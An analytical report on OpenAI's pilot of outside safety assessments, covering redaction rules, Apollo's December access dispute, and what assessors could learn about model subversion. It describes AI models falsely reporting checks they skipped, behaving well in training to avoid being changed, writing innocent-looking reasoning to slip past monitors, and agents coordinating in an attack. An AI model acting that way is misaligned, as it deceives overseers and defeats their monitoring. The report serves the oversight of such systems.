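Under the contract terms OpenAI released in 2025, the company could block an outside tester's report by declining to approve it, though it did approve reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. For the pilot, OpenAI said that assessors would publish independently, but that it could redact confidential information and request delays. The pilot's rules are better for assessors, but OpenAI keeps a lot of control over the evidence readers see, and Transluce cannot publish anything about some of the models it tests.

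### From a finding to a public report

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. It has editorial control, so it decides whether the evidence for a finding is good enough and how to word the conclusion. OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information".

The last category, non-public information, covers almost everything an assessor sees inside OpenAI, including the names of its tests and the date someone last repaired a monitor. OpenAI could object to nearly any detail, so how much Transluce can publish depends heavily on whether it can reject those objections.

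The public terms do not settle who has the final say over redactions. Transluce writes that OpenAI can "request" them, which suggests that Transluce can refuse. But OpenAI told NPR that assessors could publish after the company had redacted confidential information, which suggests that OpenAI decides. Transluce also warns that redactions could keep it from sharing the full evidence for its claims, which would be an unlikely concern if it could refuse any request. OpenAI probably has the final say, in most cases, on whether a particular fact is confidential, while Transluce decides what to conclude.

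Even on that reading, the pilot is better for assessors than the old contracts. A tester who needed written approval could not publish if OpenAI never answered. Under the pilot, OpenAI has to identify what it wants removed, and the assessor can publish the rest.

In one excerpt from the old contracts, confidentiality expired after two years for everything except trade secrets. The pilot may not have a similar limit, since Transluce does not mention an expiry date for redactions. Two years is a very long time in AI, but a time limit would at least let other researchers check later whether an assessor had been right.

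OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, as its September principles allowed. Neither Transluce's terms for the pilot nor Apollo's posted summary of its own terms includes a maximum delay.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, offers a benchmark. When Transluce finds a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, it generally gives the developer no more than 60 days' notice before publishing. The period can be extended if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. For deception and manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make the fix in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just keep people from choosing a safer product.

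Developers have no reliable way to remove a tendency to deceive, so the answer to the first of these questions will often be unfavorable. Under its usual rules, Transluce might therefore publish such a finding immediately. But the policy makes an exception for binding agreements with developers, so OpenAI's terms take priority and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of those rules.

Even a 60-day delay in publishing can keep a problem from the public until the next model is out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. If an assessor had found a serious problem in Sol on its release day and waited 60 days to publish, the public would have learned about it only after Astra's release.

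### How the assessors' terms differ

Apollo plans two reports, the first on whether training rewards subversion and the second on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Each will include the methods, conclusions, limitations and any questions Apollo could not assess. If the first report comes out during the second stage, Apollo will learn how OpenAI handles redactions before negotiating the second report.

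In the thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to judge them. Facts from conversations with staff need attestation or independent confirmation.

The word "simply" leaves OpenAI some room to object to findings that embarrass it. Such findings will usually rest on internal records, so OpenAI can often object that the evidence is confidential, whatever its actual motive. The rule still helps Apollo, because OpenAI has to give a reason that Apollo can dispute.

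METR's terms are less clear. OpenAI has described what METR will examine, and OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay presumably apply. METR may again let the company approve which non-public facts it discloses, as it did for the *Frontier Risk Report*, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as its work progresses. That could mean a detailed account of a training run that went wrong, or a technical paper about a new method that barely mentions OpenAI's models. The technical paper seems more likely because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience.

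A dash in the table means that the detail is unconfirmed.

| | Planned publication | What OpenAI can ask to remove | Results on internal-only models | Right to explain limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | Yes |
| Transluce | One report | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not publishable | Yes |
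| METR | – | Confidential information, under the general rules | – | – |
| Goodfire | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information, under the general rules | – | – |

The biggest uncertainty for Apollo is whether, like Transluce, it is barred from publishing findings about internal-only models. Apollo's summary does not mention such a ban. A ban would severely limit the first report, because Apollo is studying how models change during training and most training checkpoints are never released to the public.

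### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Under the 2025 contracts OpenAI had a veto over anything testers wanted to publish, but in the pilot it mostly does not.

If Apollo concludes that a stage of training rewarded models for breaking rules covertly, OpenAI cannot have that conclusion removed just because it looks bad. It can ask Apollo to take out the transcripts and scoring software that led to the conclusion, which would leave readers able to read the conclusion but not check it. It can also ask Apollo to publish later. Either request could seriously damage the report, but the public would still eventually learn that Apollo had found a problem.

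A conclusion is harder to separate from its evidence when the conclusion is itself confidential. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors did not cover one type of agent, OpenAI could reasonably argue that publishing the details would help an attacker. Apollo might then write only that it had found "a significant gap in monitoring", and readers would not know whether the gap affected a few experiments or half the company's agents. After enough redactions like this, readers could learn very little from a report even if it kept all its original conclusions.

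Transluce has agreed in advance not to publish any results from its work on internal-only models. This ban is stricter than a veto by OpenAI would be, but fairer in one respect, because it covers flattering results as well as embarrassing ones. That advantage would disappear if OpenAI could waive the ban for results it liked, and Transluce has not said whether OpenAI can do so.

### When the problem is in an unreleased model

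In this invented case, OpenAI tests whether coding agents lie about their work, and two of its models pass. Customers already use one of them, and the other is internal-only. Transluce runs its own test, in which an agent can save time by skipping some checks and then has to report what it did. The released model reports honestly in all 1,000 runs. In 180 of 1,000 runs, the internal-only model claims to have done checks that it skipped, and its raw chain of thought shows that it knew it had skipped them.

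The public would learn that the released model was honest and that Transluce's test agreed with OpenAI's. Both are true, but they would lead readers to overrate OpenAI's test, which is what Transluce came to assess. All the evidence that OpenAI's test misses deception comes from the model that Transluce cannot write about.

Transluce could add that it had tested an internal-only model, that it could not publish the results, and that this had meaningfully affected its conclusions. An attentive reader might guess what had happened, but OpenAI might object that the statement reveals the result. Transluce could avoid this objection by including the same statement whatever it found, but then readers would learn nothing about the model from it.

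The Safety and Security Committee would learn much more, because Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings, presumably including those on internal-only models. The committee would see the 180 false reports and know that OpenAI's own test had missed the problem. It could ask whether staff were still using the model and whether any safety case relied on the faulty test. The terms Transluce published don't require the committee to ask these questions or to tell anyone outside the company.

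OpenAI's executives would probably learn as much as the committee, and perhaps sooner. Transluce plans to share its insights with the company and the public, and the staff who wrote the test would need the details to fix it. The executives could have the model retrained or stop using it. If they did neither, the committee might notice, but customers and members of Congress would have no way to find out.

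This arrangement works reasonably well for fixing problems, because the people who can fix them get the information, but it does much less for accountability. The July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor who had found warning signs in that model could not have published them.

OpenAI might later release the model in the example. Under the 2025 contracts, a model counted as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date, so a release could change what testers were allowed to publish. If Transluce's agreement works the same way, Transluce could eventually report the 180 cases, but only once customers were using the model. Even then, there might be a dispute about whether it was the same model, because the old definition treated each version and snapshot separately and OpenAI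 would probably have trained the model further before releasing it.

OpenAI has some good reasons for the ban. Competitors could use results on an unreleased model to learn what it can do and when to expect it, and an early version's faults may be a poor guide to the finished product. These reasons are strongest for measurements of ability, and weaker for a finding that "one internal model" lied in 18% of runs, published without the model's name, date or a description of its skills.

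OpenAI has also accepted more openness before, when METR based the public conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report* partly on tests of the company's internal models. Combining four companies made it easier to protect each one's secrets, but the report shows that assessors can publish useful conclusions about internal models without revealing much confidential information. OpenAI could have let Transluce publish general conclusions and asked it to remove identifying details.

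### Taking a dispute to the board

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

Direct access is the most valuable part of this process because it prevents an executive from ending a dispute by ignoring it. The committee is also well placed to judge redactions, since it will have the full findings and can compare them with the public version to see whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or just an embarrassing number.

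Transluce has not said whether the committee can overrule the executives, how quickly it must respond, or whether the report has to wait for its response. If the report does have to wait, every dispute will delay it, and Transluce might accept a redaction it considers unjustified in order to publish while the finding is still useful. Transluce also hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, which is another reason not to contest every redaction.

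The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is not an outside referee. The arrangement lets Transluce report directly to the board, as September's open letter asked, and resembles the reporting line in the White House Accord. OpenAI lists "Oversight and dispute resolution" among the pilot's general protocols, so the other assessors probably have a similar route. Only Transluce is known to be sending the committee its unredacted findings.

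### Telling readers what is missing

When OpenAI withholds evidence, the assessors' main protection is meta-transparency, the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits they worked under. Apollo Research calls this an essential part of its pilot. Transluce will use the AEF-1 standard to describe its working conditions and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

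Meta-transparency, which means disclosing how redactions affect the evidence in a report, can keep readers from mistaking a redacted report for a thin investigation. If OpenAI removes the transcripts behind one of Apollo's conclusions, Apollo can say that it read them, that they were central to its reasoning, and that the remaining evidence alone would not convince a sceptic. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep redactions narrow, because a report full of such explanations would look worse than one with a few awkward transcripts.

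It also lets assessors say who was responsible for each gap. Transluce may withhold some of its own material, such as test prompts that would be useless for future assessments if developers had seen them, so readers should know whether Transluce or OpenAI chose to leave out an example.

But with only an explanation and not the evidence, other researchers could not check whether Apollo had misread a transcript or overlooked an innocent interpretation. They would have to trust Apollo, much as they had to trust METR in August, when OpenAI kept most of the raw excerpts out of the public report on the Hugging Face incident. METR said it had flagged any important redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement to rely on that.

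The problem would worsen if OpenAI publicly disputed a finding. OpenAI could release whichever internal records supported its side, while Apollo could not respond with the records OpenAI had redacted. Apollo could point out the imbalance, but readers would still see more of OpenAI's evidence than of Apollo's.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting a second assessor read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first assessor's conclusion. For example, METR could check a disputed passage in Apollo's report. Both already handle sensitive material from OpenAI, so the added risk of a leak would be small. Readers still would not see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of it.

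Meta-transparency works best for complaints about access, because an assessor can describe what it asked for and did not get without revealing any secrets. Apollo made such a complaint before its first report, saying publicly by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes.

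## The December dispute over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what Apollo would be allowed to examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes reported the complaint on 4 December, 18 days after OpenAI announced the pilot. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) gave a fuller account the next day.

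Critics had already argued that the pilot was too narrow to meet the pledge in Altman's post. Meinke's complaint is more serious because it implies that OpenAI was giving Apollo less than it had offered in November. The November announcement offered access to several models, along with checkpoints and monitoring records, for examining four claims about subversion.

### What each side said

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had mischaracterised the "initial access" that OpenAI meant to give Apollo. He added that OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking.

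Both may have been sincere, since Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access. OpenAI may have offered one part of one model's training as a first step and expected to add more, while Apollo, with no firm promise of more, treated the offer as the whole assessment. But Chen, as Faisal quotes him, did not say what the initial access would include. If OpenAI had planned to give Apollo three models, saying so would have been a much better answer.

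The access Meinke described would fall short of the announcement, even as a first step. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", as well as monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. "Selected" lets OpenAI choose the models, but the sentence is hard to read as promising only one.

Chen's complaint about publicity is weaker, because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The two sides may have had the final reports in mind, and a partner who posts about every disagreement would be tiresome to work with. But if Apollo had waited until its report to mention the problem, it would have been too late to fix. Chen's reply also shows that important terms were still open almost three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreement.

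When Axios asked Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, about Meinke's comments, she said the company had "walked the walk" on safety. As Faisal quotes her, she did not address how much Apollo could see, so her answer is not evidence for either side.

Nightingale, the safety group whose founder had criticised the pilot in November, wrote a memo supporting Apollo. It wrote that the access was "less than what OpenAI promised in their announcement" and insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims. Neither news report says whether Nightingale had seen the contract or was relying on Apollo's description, so its statement about what OpenAI promised may add little evidence beyond Meinke's own account. Its judgment that the access was insufficient follows from the claims themselves, so anyone can check it.

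Apollo wanted more access, and complaining publicly might help it get some. In September, it had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access, and EconoTimes reports that it had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. But Apollo also had a lot to lose by falling out with a company whose models it had tested for two years, and OpenAI could easily expose an invented restriction by publishing the relevant terms. Meinke's description is therefore probably close to what OpenAI had told Apollo, though it may leave out plans for later access.

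### What the contract would settle

Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke the agreement or Apollo accepted looser wording than it should have. The main unknowns are:

- whether the contract defines the scope by the four claims or by a list of models and records
- whether "one part" means a whole reinforcement learning run or a short stretch between two checkpoints
- whether OpenAI has committed to the second stage or can decide later
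- who decides when the two sides read a term differently
- when the four months began, and whether a dispute stops the clock

The size of the "part" matters a great deal. A whole reinforcement learning run could give six people more than enough to read. METR's assignment covers one such run, which suits METR because its question is about that run. Apollo's claims are about OpenAI's models more generally, including what they do after training.

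It is also unclear whether Apollo took the disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee before Meinke went public. Transluce's own terms let it take disagreements there.

### Apollo once suggested narrow slices

OpenAI could defend starting small by citing Apollo's own proposal. In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggested a first pilot in which the developer and the evaluator pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. For example, the model might reason much more about how to please its grader at the later checkpoint. The developer would share only the training data used between the two checkpoints. The paper also suggested practising on an old training run, whose secrets would matter less to competitors.

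Apollo proposed such caution because some secrets are much harder to protect than others. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect it by limiting how much anyone copies. Details of an algorithm are easy to remember, and evaluators need some of them to interpret the records of a reinforcement learning run. For example, they need to know how the developer treats failed attempts.

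Still, Apollo meant these slices to help both sides develop methods, and did not suggest that one slice would be enough to verify four broad safety claims. Under its proposal, the two sides would choose a slice in which something interesting had happened, whereas nobody has said how OpenAI chose the part of training it offered in December. Apollo also wrote the proposal two months before Altman promised employee-like access.

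OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that a wider assessment would delay its products. Apollo pointed out in July that evaluators can study a training run while it is in progress, so the developer does not have to delay releasing a finished model.

### What Apollo could say about each claim

People at Apollo had been working on arguments like the four claims for at least two years. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer could argue that its system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The co-authors included Meinke, as well as Korbak and Balesni, two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed this autumn. Some of the pilot's critics have therefore worked closely together, which is a reason not to treat their views as entirely independent.

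The table sets out the evidence each claim requires and how much of it Apollo could get from one part of one model's training.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the narrow access could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Models' attempts at tasks and the rewards they received, from every stage of training; example answers used in training; records of interventions | Whether that part of training rewarded it |
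| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Apollo's own tests on several models and checkpoints, with raw chains of thought and checks for test recognition | How one model behaved in tests at one point |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of agents' work inside OpenAI, including work no monitor flagged; a list of what the monitors cover | Nothing directly |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials of the monitors on known cases; comparison of written reasoning with activations; a record of any training that affected the reasoning | Whether the monitors could follow one model's reasoning at one point |

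Narrow access would be most useful for disproving the first claim, since a few cases of rewarded subversion would be enough.

Confirming the claim would be much harder. Apollo Research describes two ways training could teach a model to scheme. One is a specific mistake, such as a bad set of example answers, which the developer can find and remove. The other is a mild pressure spread across hundreds of training environments, none of which looks very bad alone. An assessor who saw only one part of the training would probably miss the second. Apollo worried in July that developers' own teams would be pushed to conclude that every failure was the first, easily fixed kind.

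A record of rewards that all look deserved can also mislead, because a model might behave well in training to avoid being changed. There are early signs that models can reason this way. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour.

On the second claim, Apollo could learn something useful from even one checkpoint if it could question the model directly and adapt its tests to the answers. It might catch a tendency that later training would hide. It would learn much less if OpenAI ran a fixed set of tests and sent back the results. In either case, the findings would apply only to that checkpoint, and OpenAI might train the model for weeks afterwards.

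OpenAI's version of this claim is easier to support than the one Apollo Research first proposed. Apollo's version required tests to suggest that a model has no propensity for subversion, while OpenAI's requires only that tests do not elicit subversion. A model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would satisfy OpenAI's version.

The narrow scope fails most clearly on the third claim, because training records do not cover internal use. In training, a model mostly attempts tasks that the developer has set, but in internal use it may edit the company's code or help build the next model, which would give it far better opportunities to tamper with a successor. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, wrote that Anthropic's Claude was leading 26% of that company's internal AI research and development in September, up from under 1% in February.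 OpenAI's figure may differ, but an assessor who saw none of OpenAI's internal research could not say whether a model had ever tried to subvert it.

Apollo might guess how a model would behave in deployment from how it behaved in training. That guess would be least reliable for the models that matter most, because a competently subversive model would wait to misbehave until it thought nobody was watching.

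The fourth claim affects how much weight the others deserve. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it both chooses well when to act and reasons in a way that is too obscure to follow. If Apollo could show that OpenAI's monitors reliably interpret a model's reasoning, a lack of suspicious findings elsewhere would be much more reassuring.

Access to one part of one model's training would let Apollo test the monitors on that model, but Apollo would also need the history of the run. If staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning, they might respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. This may be sensible once, but doing it many times may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while its behaviour stays the same. Apollo could find this pattern in a complete log of interventions, but might see only one harmless correction in a short stretch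 of training.

A good result might not hold for later models, either. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). If he is right, Apollo would have to repeat this part of the assessment for each important new model.

### A sampling example

A hypothetical example shows how much reviewers can learn with good evidence from one stage of training. Apollo draws 10,000 transcripts at random from one reinforcement learning run. Its reviewers recognise subversion whenever they see it, and they find none.

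If 0.03% of the run's transcripts (3 in every 10,000) contained subversion, the chance of finding none in 10,000 transcripts would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. Apollo could therefore say with 95% confidence that subversion occurred in less than about 0.03% of the run's transcripts.

That would be a strong result, but it would not show that subversion never happened. If the run produced 100 million transcripts, a rate just under 0.03% would still allow almost 30,000 cases. Someone assessing a chatbot's rudeness could ignore a rate that low, but a few successful attempts at subversion could do serious damage.

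The result also gives no information about other stages of training. If the sampled run produced a tenth of the transcripts from the model's training, and 1% of the rest contained subversion, the overall rate would be about 0.9%, thirty times the limit Apollo had established for its run, with no change in Apollo's sample.

Reviewers will also miss some cases. To allow for this, Apollo would have to divide the 0.03% by the share of cases its reviewers catch:

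| Share of subversion the reviewers catch | Highest rate consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 0.03% |
| 50% | about 0.06% |
| 10% | about 0.3% |
| 1% | about 3% |

Apollo could estimate the share by secretly adding known examples to the sample and counting how many its reviewers notice. But examples written by people may be easier to spot than those from a model that is trying to hide. If a model's reasoning is unreadable, the true share could be close to zero, and the sample would then provide almost no evidence.

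The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated on a shared message board. If Apollo's 10,000 transcripts came from 100 groups of 100 agents, and the agents in each group always acted alike, Apollo would have only 100 independent observations. It could then rule out only the possibility that subversion occurred in more than about 3% of groups.

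Finally, the sample has to be random. If OpenAI picked the transcripts, or removed some before Apollo drew its sample, none of these percentages would hold for the whole run.

### Who should do the evaluating

The dispute also matters because OpenAI has offered assessments like Apollo's as an alternative to government evaluation. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. It says the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations. Altman supports some federal rules, so the disagreement is mainly about who should examine the models. On the day OpenAI announced the pilot, he told a conference that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", NPR reported.

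The point about expertise has some merit. Apollo admitted in July that nobody yet knew how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access. A new government office would have to learn how while competing with AI companies for staff. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable evaluators, though the United States might not be able to do so quickly.

OpenAI had chosen Apollo for its expertise in this exact subject, but in December Apollo complained that OpenAI would not let it see enough to use that expertise. If OpenAI can define the scope so narrowly, hosting better experts will not help much.

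The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would take part of that decision away from AI companies by placing government evaluators inside them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A law could specify which models and records the evaluators may see, and a company could not end the arrangement because it disliked a finding. But the draft is a long way from becoming law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would not help anyone assess the models OpenAI is training this winter.

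A vague law could also lead to the same argument Apollo is having now. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, which is run by a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Under that framework, credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois's law on annual audits. An auditor with a legal duty to report but access to only one part of one model's training still could not assess most of Apollo's claims.

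One dispute in the first weeks of a pilot is limited evidence against voluntary assessments in general. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, and in November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The public learned something important from the report, but a company might prefer a narrower assessment because a revealing report can increase the pressure for laws.

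Apollo and OpenAI were still talking on 5 December, so OpenAI could still widen Apollo's access. Apollo needs a random sample of agents' internal work to assess the third claim properly, so more training data alone would not be enough.
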